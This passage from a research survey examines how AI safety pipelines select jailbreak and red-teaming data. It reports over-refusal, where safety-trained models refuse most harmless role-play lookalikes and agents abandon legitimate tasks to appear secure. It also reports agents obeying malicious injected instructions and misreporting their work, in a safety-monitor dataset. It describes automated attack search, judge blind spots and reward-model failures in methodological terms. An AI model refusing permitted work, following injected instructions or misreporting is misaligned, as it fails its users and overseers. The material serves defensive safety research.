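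Markov and colleagues compared this mixture with purely random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 from real traffic in each of three rounds. The mixture found 10 to 22 times as much undesired content, depending on the category. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the examples it selected, compared with 0.03% under random selection, or about 13 in 2,000 compared with less than one. The classifier also improved more with the mixture in every category.

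The seeds were enough to start the search but were a poor substitute for real data. Markov and colleagues measured performance on real traffic with a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the undesired content with fewer false alarms. For self-harm, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score only to 0.086, while adding a further 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised it to 0.621.

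The classifier also gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of the hateful examples in the academic seed datasets were tweets. When a classifier selects data for labeling, a quirk like this affects what people label next. After several rounds, some subcategories still had very few examples. The team gave GPT-3 those examples and asked for more, which only works once somebody has found at least one.

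Google's advertising team replaced the seed set with a written description. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) give a language model a definition of, for example, clickbait and have it label a large number of ads. Fewer than 1% of the ads are clickbait, and the untrained model misses many of them. The process then groups the ads by label, finds where the two sets of groups overlap, and sends human experts pairs of similar ads with different labels. The next version of the model is trained on the experts' labels.

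A 3.25-billion-parameter model trained on 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples agreed with the experts much better than one trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. Agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A 1.8-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the experts' labels were also far more reliable than the crowd's.

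If the first model classifies an unsafe ad as harmless, and no similar ad carries the clickbait label, no expert will review it. The evaluation wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because its examples come from the same selected pairs.

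## What training on the hardest prompts does to the model

After a pipeline collects failures, developers must choose which ones to train on. The prompts that the target model fails on most often seem the natural choice, since they leave the most to correct. Gupta and colleagues tested this choice on safety data, using two Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters.

### Five training sets

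For the 8B model, the attack prompts came from the 2,388 of 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts on which it had failed sometimes but not always. Gupta and colleagues compared five training sets:

- **Hard:** the 1,194 of these prompts with the highest harmful rates, all of which failed at least about 9% of the time.
- **Random:** 1,194 prompts drawn at random from the same 2,388.
- **Control:** an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts.
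- **Hard-Mixed:** the Hard prompts, alternating with an equal number of harmless lookalikes. These use the same role-play and hypothetical framing as the attacks but ask for nothing harmful.
- **Random-Mixed:** the Random prompts, alternating with the same lookalikes.

Each attack prompt is paired with the same safe target response in every set that includes it. Any difference between Hard and Random therefore comes from the choice of prompts, or from chance. The team trained the models with LoRA, which adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then tested the models on WildJailbreak prompts kept out of training.

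### Fewer harmful responses, many more refusals

| Training set | Attack success rate, 8B | Refusal of harmless lookalikes, 8B | Attack success rate, 3B | Refusal of harmless lookalikes, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
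| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training the 8B model on the Hard set cut its attack success rate from 11.5% to 2.1%, but the model then refused 83.8% of the harmless lookalikes, up from 22.4%. It also refused 32.0% of plain harmless requests, up from 4.5%. The Random set had almost the same effect on every measure, so the ranking by difficulty had little to do with the increase in refusals. Fine-tuning in general does not account for the increase either, since the Control set raised refusal of lookalikes by only ten percentage points.

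The likely cause is that both sets leave out harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Such prompts have a selection probability of zero, because a harmless request can't produce the kind of failure the judges detect. Every elaborate role-play in the sets is therefore an attack with a safe response as the training target, so the model can fit the data by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak.

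Adding the lookalikes undid much of the damage. With Hard-Mixed, refusal of lookalikes fell to 49.0%, though the attack success rate rose to 5.1%. The choice between hard and random prompts also began to matter. With Random-Mixed, more attacks succeeded (7.9%), but the model needlessly refused far fewer lookalikes (30.0%). Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts push the model towards blanket refusal, while a broader range of attacks teaches it finer distinctions, but they didn't test this explanation.

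The better choice between the two mixed sets depends on the mix of requests in deployment. Suppose users send 10,000 role-play requests, 100 of them harmful, and the rates from the tests hold. Choosing Hard-Mixed over Random-Mixed then prevents about 3 harmful responses and causes about 1,900 extra refusals of harmless requests. If half of the 10,000 requests are harmful, the same choice prevents 140 harmful responses and causes 950 extra refusals. The severity of the harm also matters, but the harmful rate doesn't measure it, so a prompt that draws a mild violation half the time ranks above one that draws dangerous instructions once in twenty tries.

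The 3B model showed the same pattern. Training on either attack set without lookalikes cut its attack success rate to about 1%, so the choice of prompts could make almost no difference. With lookalikes, training on the hardest half again led to fewer successful attacks and more refusals. The smaller model was also worse at telling attacks from lookalikes, and refused more than half of the lookalikes whichever mixed set it trained on. Training on the Control set, which contains no attacks, cut its attack success rate from 20.1% to 11.8%, so some of its gain in safety came from something other than the attacks.

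The gains were also uneven across tests. On WildGuardMix, another collection of attacks, the original 8B model had an attack success rate of 3.2%. Hard-Mixed lowered it only to 2.9%, and Random-Mixed raised it to 4.4%. Gupta and colleagues write that after mixing, attack success rates stayed well below the original model's on all three safety tests, but these two figures don't support that. On the third test, a set of plainly harmful requests called ClearHarm, the rate fell from 1.1% to about zero.

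Gupta and colleagues list a single random seed for the experiment, so small differences, such as the one between Hard and Random without lookalikes, could be noise. The gap between the two mixed sets is more convincing because it appeared on both models. But both are Llama models, and nobody has repeated the comparison on another family. Gupta and colleagues decided to train on half of the prompts only after seeing how the harmful rates were distributed.

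### The missing comparison

The Random set was drawn at random from only the 2,388 prompts that had already made the model fail. The midpoints of the harmful-rate bands that Gupta and colleagues published for the 8B model give average rates of roughly 38% for the hardest half, 21% for the random half and 10% for all 5,000 prompts. The Random set is therefore easier than the Hard set but harder than an unselected sample. It should also share about half of its prompts with the Hard set, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

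The experiment measures the effect of ranking failures by difficulty. It can't show what the model gains or loses when developers train on failures instead of on prompts chosen without regard to whether the model failed on them. A random sample of 1,194 of the original 5,000 prompts would have included about 620 that never produced a harmful response. The team already had 64 safe responses to each of those, so this set would have taken little work to build.

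It is hard to guess how training on an unselected sample of attacks would have turned out. The attack success rate might have fallen less, because prompts that the model already handles well give it little to correct. Over-refusal might have been just as bad, because the sample would still contain no harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

More favourable evidence for selecting failures comes from models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal often stayed high throughout the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the answer. The researchers treated the size of this drop as a sign of failure and, from about 40,000 training examples, chose the 700 with the largest drops.

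On one of the two models, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the 700 examples cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 19% to 6%, and the full set cut it to 2%. On the other, a Qwen model trained the same way, the rate fell from 38% to 6% with the 700 examples and to 1% with the full set. The small set lowered scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test less than the full set did.

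That is a good result for 1.7% of the data, but the comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, random failures worked nearly as well as the hardest ones when the training data contained only attacks, so a random 700 might have done well here too. The comparison also doesn't measure over-refusal, where Gupta and colleagues found most of the downside.

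### Questions written to fool a model

An older experiment on question answering did include an unselected group. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third simply wrote questions. Workers in the first two groups earned a 15-cent bonus for every question the model answered wrongly.

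Each worker wrote five questions per passage. If, say, two of the five fooled BERT, the team put those two into one training set, two chosen at random from the same five into another, and two from the ordinary group into a third. The three sets therefore covered the same passages and had the same number of questions, about 11,300 each.

Training on questions written to fool a model generally helped with other questions of that kind. On a test that earlier researchers had built to fool RoBERTa, a model of BERT's generation, RoBERTa answered 21.9% of the questions exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. But on 9 of 12 datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions instead, by more than ten points on six of them.

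The random draw lets us separate the effect of writing questions to fool the model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeed. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, BERT got 56.4% of answers exactly right after training on ordinary questions, 51.9% after training on a random draw of the questions written to fool it, and 42.6% after training only on those that had succeeded. Writing questions to fool the model therefore lowered the score by 4.5 points, and keeping only the successes lowered it by a further 9.3. Kaushik and colleagues found that models trained on the random draw typically did better on the adversarial tests as well than models trained on the successes.

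A possible reason is that the questions had shifted towards BERT's weaknesses and away from what people normally ask. In validation sets of 1,130 questions, the ordinary group had 148 "when" questions, the random draw had 103 and the successes had 50. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers seeking a bonus learned to ask about other things, and the filter then removed most of the remaining date questions. A sample of the questions written against BERT also contained more numerical reasoning, and training on such questions often helped on DROP, a test that requires it.

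These models are far smaller and less capable than current ones, and every question had a correct answer in the passage. Safety training also aims largely at resisting attacks, so better results on adversarial tests matter more there than in question answering. The experiment still suggests an easy change to safety pipelines, which is to keep some of the attacks that the target model resisted, because discarding the failed attempts did more harm than writing questions adversarially did.

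### Choosing the answers as well as the prompts

Fine-tuning on written examples requires a target response for each prompt, so the choice of targets can also bias the data. Because Gupta and colleagues used the model's own safe responses as targets, they lost the five prompts on which the 8B model always failed and the eight on which the 3B model always failed. These numbers are small partly because the team sampled 64 responses to every prompt. If a model fails on a prompt 80% of the time, a pipeline that samples only four responses has a 41% chance of losing that prompt.

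The same rule did more damage to the set of harmless lookalikes. For each lookalike, the team sampled four responses from the model and kept the prompt if at least one wasn't a refusal. The 8B model refused all four times on about 9% of the lookalikes, so the filter dropped them. The model refused lookalikes 17.5% of the time overall, so if its refusals had been spread evenly, only about 0.1% of the prompts would have drawn four refusals. The refusals were instead concentrated on certain prompts, and the filter removed many of the worst cases of over-refusal from the data meant to correct it.

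Hard prompts are also more likely to have bad targets. Suppose the judges miss 10% of harmful responses and make no other mistakes. If the model fails on a prompt 10% of the time, about 1% of the responses that the judges pass as safe are harmful. If it fails 80% of the time, the figure is 29%, because there are more harmful responses to miss and fewer safe ones. The 8B model failed at least 80% of the time on 115 of the prompts in its training pool. A vote among three judges usually reduces such errors, but not when the judges tend to miss the same harmful responses.

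One way around the lack of safe responses is to write new ones. Yin and colleagues, whose method has an agent repair its own failed attempts, compared several sources of training targets. They used Qwen3-8B-Instruct as the agent and tested it on legitimate tasks in which the text it reads contains malicious instructions, and on harmful user requests.

| Training targets | Malicious instructions followed | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests carried out |
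|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| The failed attempts themselves | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-repairs without any checks | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Self-repairs chosen for security alone | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Repairs by a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Self-repairs chosen for balance (full method) | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

Training the agent to imitate its failed attempts made it slightly worse. Training it on its own repairs helped a good deal, even when the repairs weren't checked, because the agent had received feedback on what went wrong. Choosing repairs for security alone blocked nearly as many attacks as the full method, but the agent completed 28.6% of its legitimate tasks instead of 39.2%. An agent can always make an attempt more secure by abandoning the task, so choosing for security alone favours repairs that do this.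 The choice of training targets therefore produced the agent's version of over-refusal.

The full method also beat repairs by a stronger model. Yin and colleagues take this as support for using the agent's own repairs, because those stay close to the mistakes it makes. But the full method adds reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning, which may account for most of the difference, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Without that stage, the agent followed malicious instructions 57.2% of the time, completed 36.1% of its tasks and carried out 17.2% of harmful requests, about the same as with the stronger model's repairs.

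Self-repair also has its own selection effect, because a failure adds a repair to the training data only if at least one repair attempt passes the checks. With one attempt per failure, the trained agent still followed malicious instructions 63.8% of the time, compared with 54.0% with eight attempts and 53.2% with sixteen. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that weak models may be unable to repair complex failures. The training data then contain mostly mistakes that the model can already sometimes fix.

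For each prompt that always fails, Gupta and colleagues propose that a stronger model write a safe response, the target model rewrite it in its own words, and the same judges check the result. The proposal is untested, but the two sources of repairs gave similar results, which suggests that little would be lost by using a stronger model where the target model has no safe answer of its own.

### Whether to correct the bias during training

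Developers can use corrective weights in training as well as in measurement. Examples that the selection rule was less likely to pick then count more in the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The weighted loss estimates the error on the whole pool instead of on the selected examples.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether weighting the loss to correct for sampling bias produces better models. It did for a linear regression, which reached nearly the best possible error from only a few points. But it made a neural network of about 80,000 parameters slightly worse at classifying handwritten digits, in both loss and accuracy, even though the weighted loss was a more accurate estimate of the true risk. In three variations of the neural network experiment, the weighting made no clear difference in one and did slight harm in the other two.

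Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias, overfitting, which has the opposite sign. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss understates the true loss. Selection raises the training loss because the selected examples are unusually hard. Suppose the true loss is 0.50, overfitting lowers the measured loss by 0.20, and selection raises it by 0.15. The plain training loss is then 0.45, which is nearly right. Correcting for selection alone gives 0.30, which is much too low.

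The measurements fit this explanation. For the linear regression, overfitting was small compared with sampling bias, so removing the sampling bias helped. For the network trained on digits, the two were similar in size and partly cancelled. On pictures of clothing, overfitting was much larger than sampling bias, so the correction could help only a little. If this explanation is right, a preference for hard examples acts as a rough form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

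If this explanation is right, the correction should help a neural network that overfits very little. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this with networks that treat their own number of layers as uncertain and favour shallow, simple versions when data are scarce. These networks overfit less than one of the network types Farquhar and colleagues used, but the correction left performance on new data essentially unchanged on the regression tasks they examined.

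Murray and colleagues propose a different explanation. A model's expected error includes bias and variance, which is how much the result changes from one training sample to another. The weights remove bias but add variance, and the two effects may roughly balance. They view overfitting as a form of variance, which always adds to the error and can't cancel a bias. The weights help a linear regression because a few points are enough to determine a straight line, so the extra variance is small.

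The extra variance can be large when sampling is very uneven. In the earlier 1,000-prompt example, the correct weights are 4.5 for each easy prompt and 0.125 for each hard one, so one easy prompt counts as much as 36 hard ones. By a common rule of thumb, 100 draws weighted this way carry about as much information as 25 unweighted ones.

Neither explanation is well established. Murray and colleagues didn't test theirs directly, and their paper is inconsistent about whether sampling bias or overfitting is larger in their networks. They write in two places that sampling bias is larger, in which case the correction should help, but in another that overfitting is larger on the datasets shown. If overfitting is larger, their result doesn't count against Farquhar and colleagues. Both teams did find that weighting the training loss didn't help the neural networks they tried.

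Later work has not settled whether the bias itself is harmless. In *Debiased Active Learning with Variational Gradient Rectifier*, Chen, Wang and colleagues treat the preference for hard examples as a problem and correct for it with the unlabelled data, which still follow the original distribution. They tested this with six uncertainty measures on six text-classification datasets, and it improved accuracy in almost all of the 36 combinations. But training on unlabelled data often helps anyway, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with sampling bias.

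None of these experiments used safety data or a large language model. But a language model with billions of parameters and about a thousand training examples is much more like the neural networks than the linear regression, so a developer has little reason to expect reweighting the examples to help much. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, reweighting could not have removed the bias, because the hardest-half rule could never select the easier prompts or the harmless lookalikes.

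## How repeated rounds and the judge narrow the search

Most safety pipelines run for several rounds and use earlier failures to decide what to test next. Suppose a pipeline sorts its prompts into categories such as fraud and self-harm. A category that produces an early failure gets more tests, which produce more failures, which lead to still more tests. The search can therefore concentrate on a category that is no riskier than the others.

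### Early luck

Suppose categories A and B each have a true failure rate of 10%. A developer tests each one 20 times and expects two failures from each, but chance produces three from A and one from B. (A gap of at least two failures occurs about 42% of the time.) The developer then divides the next 100 tests in proportion to the failures found so far, giving 75 to A and 25 to B. On average, these tests add 7.5 failures from A and 2.5 from B, bringing the expected totals to 10.5 and 3.5. The ratio is still three to one, so the following 100 tests will probably be split similarly.

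Most of the training data now come from A. A has failed in 10.5 of 95 tests, or 11%, and B in 3.5 of 45, or 8%. With more tests, both rates will settle near 10%. These rates are a better measure of danger than failure counts, which make A look three times as dangerous as B.

### Thompson sampling

A selection rule can avoid the worst of this by comparing failure rates and allowing for their uncertainty. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Microsoft Research, in which a model called the Challenger writes the test prompts. The system first scans each of 12 risk categories once, then uses Thompson sampling for most later picks.

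For a category with f failures in n tests, Thompson sampling draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1),

which shows how plausible each possible failure rate is, given the results so far. The category with the highest draw gets the next test. A category with a high failure rate usually draws high numbers. A category with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high number too.

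The formula gives these chances for two categories:

| Record of A | Record of B | Chance that B gets the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in 10 tests | 0 in 10 | 11% |
| 3 in 20 | 0 in 10 | 17% |
| 4 in 30 | 0 in 10 | 20% |
| 2 in 10 | 0 in 100 | 0.07% |
| 2 in 10 | no tests yet | 75% |

If categories A and B both have a true failure rate of 10%, there is a 14% chance that ten tests of each will produce two failures in one and none in the other. If A has the two failures, it has an 89% chance of getting the next test. As more tests lower A's observed failure rate from 20% to 13%, B's chance nearly doubles, although nobody has tested B again. B would have almost no chance if it had no failures in 100 tests, and it would be more likely than A to get the next test if it had never been tested.

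This correction is often too weak to even out the tests. In the extreme case where every test produces a failure, the chance that A comes next works out as

(tests of A + 1) / (all tests + 2),

so every test of A makes another test of A more likely. If no test ever produces a failure, the formula has the tests of B on top instead, and the rule favours whichever category it has tested less. Real failure rates lie between these extremes, and the split tends to be more even when failures are rare.

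Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, simulated 10,000 tests of two options with equal success rates and repeated the simulation 20,000 times. Under Thompson sampling, one option could receive anything from almost none of the tests to almost all. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) reports that, for one special case, every split has been proved equally likely in the long run, so an option is as likely to end up with about 5% of the tests as with about 50%.

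Kalvit and Zeevi found that a rival method, upper confidence bound (UCB), splits tests nearly evenly. UCB adds a bonus to each option's success rate that grows while the option goes untested. Suppose A has two failures in ten tests and B has none in ten. If the next five tests of A find nothing, the standard version of UCB switches to B, while Thompson sampling still has only a 19% chance of choosing B.

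Thompson sampling does not correct the imbalance because it is designed to find as many failures as possible, and when A and B fail equally often, a lopsided split yields as many failures as an even one. However, the lopsided split reduces coverage, meaning how much of the range of relevant requests and harms the data include.

Testing became concentrated on two categories in a 99-round run of CART. The 12 scanning rounds found no failures. The first came in round 13, in a category called cascading hallucination, where a model treats an earlier falsehood as true and builds on it. Of the 87 tests after the scan, 58 went to two categories, which would have received about 15 between them under an even split. The other ten categories had about four tests each over the whole run. A category with a 10% failure rate has a 66% chance of showing no failures in four tests. The two most-tested categories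 may have been the riskiest, but one run isn't enough to rule out luck.

CART also requires each new prompt to differ from earlier ones, for instance in language, format or the user's claimed role. The Challenger receives short descriptions of the 12 most recent prompts and the five with the highest risk scores. This discourages near-copies within a category but doesn't move the search to another category. Zhang and colleagues note that an old pattern may return once its description is no longer on the list.

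### Retraining the target so that old attacks stop working

The same narrowing affects generators, which learn to write whatever has worked before. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) trained attacker models by reinforcement learning, with a harm classifier's score as the reward. An earlier method designed to produce varied attacks still tended to settle on a few easy ones. In one example, it wrote three differently worded requests for help finding someone's home address.

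Active Attacks removes the reward for attacks that the attacker has already found. At regular intervals, the team trains the target model to refuse all the successful prompts collected so far. They also reset the attacker to its starting state and clear its memory of past attempts, so that it doesn't keep returning to the same area. The attacker then searches again against the retrained target, where the easy attacks no longer earn a reward. After the last round, the team trains the final model on the prompts from every round, to avoid giving too much weight to the latest attacks.

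Yun and colleagues trained one target on each method's prompts and attacked it with the other's. The new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the target trained on the older method's prompts, while the older method's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the target trained on the new method's prompts. Both methods used the same number of reward queries, and retraining the target added only about 6% to the training time. The prompts became more varied from round to round, levelling off after five rounds.

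This is good evidence that retraining the target widens the search, at least among harms that the classifier can detect, since a harm it misses earns no reward in any round. The trained model also kept its scores on six tests of general ability, but none of them measures over-refusal. That omission matters because the training pairs every attack with a refusal, and Gupta and colleagues found that over-refusal rose sharply when they trained on attacks without harmless lookalikes.

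### Adding data where the record is thin

Another approach is to find gaps in the collected data and fill them directly. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a safety monitor, a model that checks each action an AI agent proposes and decides whether to let it continue, ask for clarification or stop it. In this case, the monitor's own mistakes select the data.

Their taxonomy describes each violation in four ways: the rule the agent broke (12 categories), the mistake it made (10), the resulting harm (10) and the source of the pressure to misbehave (8). The team added 512 unsafe trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work). Of these, 328 target the monitor's errors, including missed violations and false alarms, and 184 target categories that had too few examples.

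Each unsafe trajectory has a harmless twin that is identical up to the step where the violation occurs and then differs in a single detail, such as a permission or a recipient. The monitor therefore can't tell them apart by topic or tone. The twins serve the same purpose as the harmless lookalikes in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, but they match the unsafe trajectories much more closely.

The additions changed the mix of violations. The share in which the agent misreported something grew 7.9-fold, the share in which it lost track of the state of its task grew 3.6-fold, and the share caused by stored memory grew 2.7-fold. The categories for environmental harm and for violations caused by a faulty or contradictory policy remained almost empty.

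Training with the added data helped the monitor catch more violations while blocking less harmless work. But Gu and colleagues tested all the additions together, so the improvement could have come mostly from the 328 trajectories based on the monitor's errors, or from the twins. GPT-5.6 wrote the task descriptions, generated the trajectories and reviewed them, so a kind of violation it fails to recognise would probably be missing from all 512.

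### Adaptive against uniform search

The best direct comparison on safety data favours adaptive search over spreading the tests evenly, which a developer might prefer given these risks. That comparison is in *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), where one model writes attack prompts by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. The target is Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The training uses a reward model, which scores responses so that reinforcement learning can push the target towards the high-scoring ones.

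The first 500 rounds sample every option equally. After that, each option has a weight that determines how often the pipeline uses it. When an attack succeeds, the weight of the options behind it changes from w to

min( w × [1 + 0.2 × J/5 + 0.2 × min(R/40, 1)], 0.15 ),

where J is the judge's harm score, from 0 to 5, and R is the reward model's score. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. An attack with the highest scores raises a weight by 40%, so an option that starts at 5% would reach the 15% cap on its fourth such success. The category that contains the option also gains weight, on the theory that related options may work too.

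The choice of 0.2 matters. Liang and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.3. The search was slow to focus on productive areas at 0.1 and risked collapsing onto a few options at 0.3, even with the cap.

They then trained the target on data from the adaptive search and, for comparison, on data from uniform sampling. The scores below are the share of responses that a judge rated completely safe on two collections of harmful requests:

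| Training data | HarmBench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness data only | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Also attacks from uniform sampling | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Also attacks from adaptive sampling | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Adaptive sampling cut unsafe responses on HarmBench from 12% to 5%, and on StrongReject from 9% to 3%. The score on a standard test of general knowledge was 0.56 either way. Uniform sampling still accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement over the starting model. The comparison doesn't cover over-refusal or the range of harms in each dataset, so it may have missed drawbacks of adaptive sampling.

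In the main experiment, the pipeline limited over-refusal by adding general helpfulness data and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The trained model wrongly refused 10% of the harmless prompts in a standard test, up from 7% before training. Without the added commonly refused prompts, the figure was 19%.

Liang and colleagues then attacked the repaired model with the same system. The discovery rate, the share of attempts that exposed a weakness, fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. This shows that the repair worked on the kinds of attack the system can generate. Liang and colleagues take it as confirmation that the repair was comprehensive, but the second search used the same taxonomy as the first, and they acknowledge that the system may cover rare, long-context and multimodal cases poorly.

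The fall also means that finding one weakness would take about 23 attempts in the second round, up from about 1.6 in the first. The system allows at most 15,000 attempts, which at that rate would yield about 645 weaknesses, far short of its usual target of 4,000.

### Twenty rounds with human writers

An older experiment suggests that adaptive collection helps only after several rounds. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage. Crowdworkers wrote sentences about ten short passages for 20 rounds. One group saw no model, a second earned bonuses for fooling a fixed model, and a third earned them for fooling a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences.

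For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences produced the most accurate model. Progress then slowed, and the sentences written against the retrained model began to give better results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on them made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. The test used about 1,000 examples that experts wrote without trying to fool a model, so the advantage wasn't limited to adversarial examples. By contrast, Kaushik and colleagues found that after a single round, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse on ordinary tests.

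Two design features probably kept the search broad. The team divided each round's sentences equally among the ten passages, so early success with one passage couldn't draw effort away from the others. They also trained on every sentence whose label passed a check, including those that hadn't fooled the model. Many safety pipelines do neither, so running more rounds may not bring them the same benefit.

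### The judge's mistakes enter the data

Every adaptive rule treats the judge's verdict as the truth. That becomes less safe as the target model improves and real failures become rarer. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, and examines 10,000 responses in each of three rounds:

| Harmful responses | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Missed |
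|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 160 | 92% | 200 |
| 200 | 180 | 196 | 48% | 20 |
| 20 | 18 | 200 | 8% | 2 |

When 200 responses are harmful, the judge flags 376 responses, and only 48% of those are harmful. If the pipeline trains the model to refuse every flagged prompt, more than half of the new training data will teach it to refuse prompts it had already answered safely. The 20 harmful responses that the judge misses never enter the data, and the pipeline records their prompts as safely handled.

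These errors do more damage when they differ across categories, because the search favors categories where the judge flags more responses. Suppose the target fails on 30% of prompts in one category, but the judge catches only a tenth of those failures, perhaps because they are in a language it handles badly. With the same 2% false positive rate, the judge flags 4.4% of responses. In a second category, the target fails on 10% of prompts and the judge catches nine-tenths of the failures, so it flags 10.8%. Thompson sampling will send most of the tests to the second category, although the target fails three times as often in the first. More rounds make the problem worse, because they add misleading evidence that the first category is fairly safe.

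CART offers some evidence that the choice of judge can change the course of a search. Zhang and colleagues tried all 49 pairings of seven models as Challenger and judge, always with Kimi K2.6 as the target. With GPT-5.5 as the Challenger, the failure rate was 27.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge and 77.0% when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was. Yet when Claude and Gemini judged Kimi's responses to a fixed set of prompts, each flagged 4.1%.

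The two judges may have scored similar responses differently, or their verdicts may have led the Challenger to search differently. Neither judge rescored the other's run, so the experiment can't separate these effects. The fixed prompts produced few failures of any kind, so they are a weak test of whether the judges agree on difficult cases. Across all 49 runs, the choice of Challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation in failure rates and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% came from particular pairings or from chance, which can't be distinguished because each pairing had only one run.

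In a separate check, six other models reviewed 282 of Kimi's verdicts from a run in which Kimi was also the Challenger and the target. They agreed with 98.9% of its decisions on whether a response was a failure. This suggests that Kimi made few random errors, but it is weaker evidence against blind spots that language models share, because no human took part in the review.

### When the reward model fails too

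In reinforcement learning, a second model's mistakes can undo the benefit of finding a failure. Liang and colleagues designed ARES around this problem and sort failures into three types:

| Type | Target model's response | Reward model | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Gives a high score to a harmful response that another model wrote | Retrain the reward model |
| B | Harmful | Gives it a low score | Train the target model |
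| C | Harmful | Gives it a high score | Retrain the reward model, then train the target |

Type C is the most serious. The pipeline has found a real failure, but training on that prompt with the existing reward model would give the harmful response a high reward and make it more likely. Collecting more prompts of this type would make the problem worse. ARES therefore repairs the reward model first, using pairs of safe and harmful responses to the prompts it scored wrongly, and then trains the target.

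The repair raised the reward model's score on a set of difficult harmful requests from 78.7% to 94.8%. It also seems to help the target. Training on 3,000 successful attacks brought the target's HarmBench score to 0.86 with the original reward model, while 2,000 samples brought it to 0.91 with the repaired one.

ARES can detect a type C failure only because it has a separate judge. If the judge also misses the harm, the pipeline counts the attack as a failed attempt, and neither the target nor the reward model gets repaired. Liang and colleagues argue that their system avoids circularity because the judge only helps find failures, while the repaired reward model guides the training. But the judge also decides which of the target's responses reach the reward model's training data, so the repaired reward model can miss the same harms as the judge.

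Three security researchers checked the judge by labeling 100 random responses. They agreed with every "safe" verdict and with 96% of the "unsafe" ones. If the sample matched the discovery rate of 63.5%, only about 36 of the verdicts were "safe". By the rule of three, finding no errors in 36 "safe" verdicts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 8% among such verdicts.

### Measuring coverage

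If a developer suspects that a search has narrowed, the simplest way to measure its coverage is to sort the collected failures into a taxonomy's categories and calculate the share of categories that contain at least one. This measure treats a category with one failure the same as a category with a thousand.

Yun and colleagues use a measure that takes the balance into account. They give two prompts a distance of 0 if they belong to the same category and 1 if they don't, and average this over all pairs. The two measures can disagree, as in this example with 100 failures and ten categories:

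| How the 100 failures are spread | Share of categories reached | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in one category, 1 in each of the other nine | 100% | 0.17 |
| About a third in each of three categories | 30% | 0.67 |
| 10 in each category | 100% | 0.91 |

The share of categories reached does not show that the first set is lopsided, and the average distance makes the second set look broad even though it omits seven categories. Publishing the count for every category avoids both problems.

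A dataset can have enough examples of every category and still miss many combinations of categories. The four parts of Gu and colleagues' taxonomy contain 40 categories in total, which can combine in 9,600 ways, and 512 trajectories can cover at most about 5% of these. Many of the combinations make no sense, but a monitor's data could still include many privacy violations and many cases of pressure from other agents without any case that involves both.

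Measuring text distance doesn't require a taxonomy. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) counts the words and phrases that prompts share, a common measure in automated red teaming. It also adds measures based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. These measures detect near-copies well. However, Yun and colleagues found that attack prompts could be far apart by embedding distance and still fall into a few categories of harm, as with the reworded requests for a home address.

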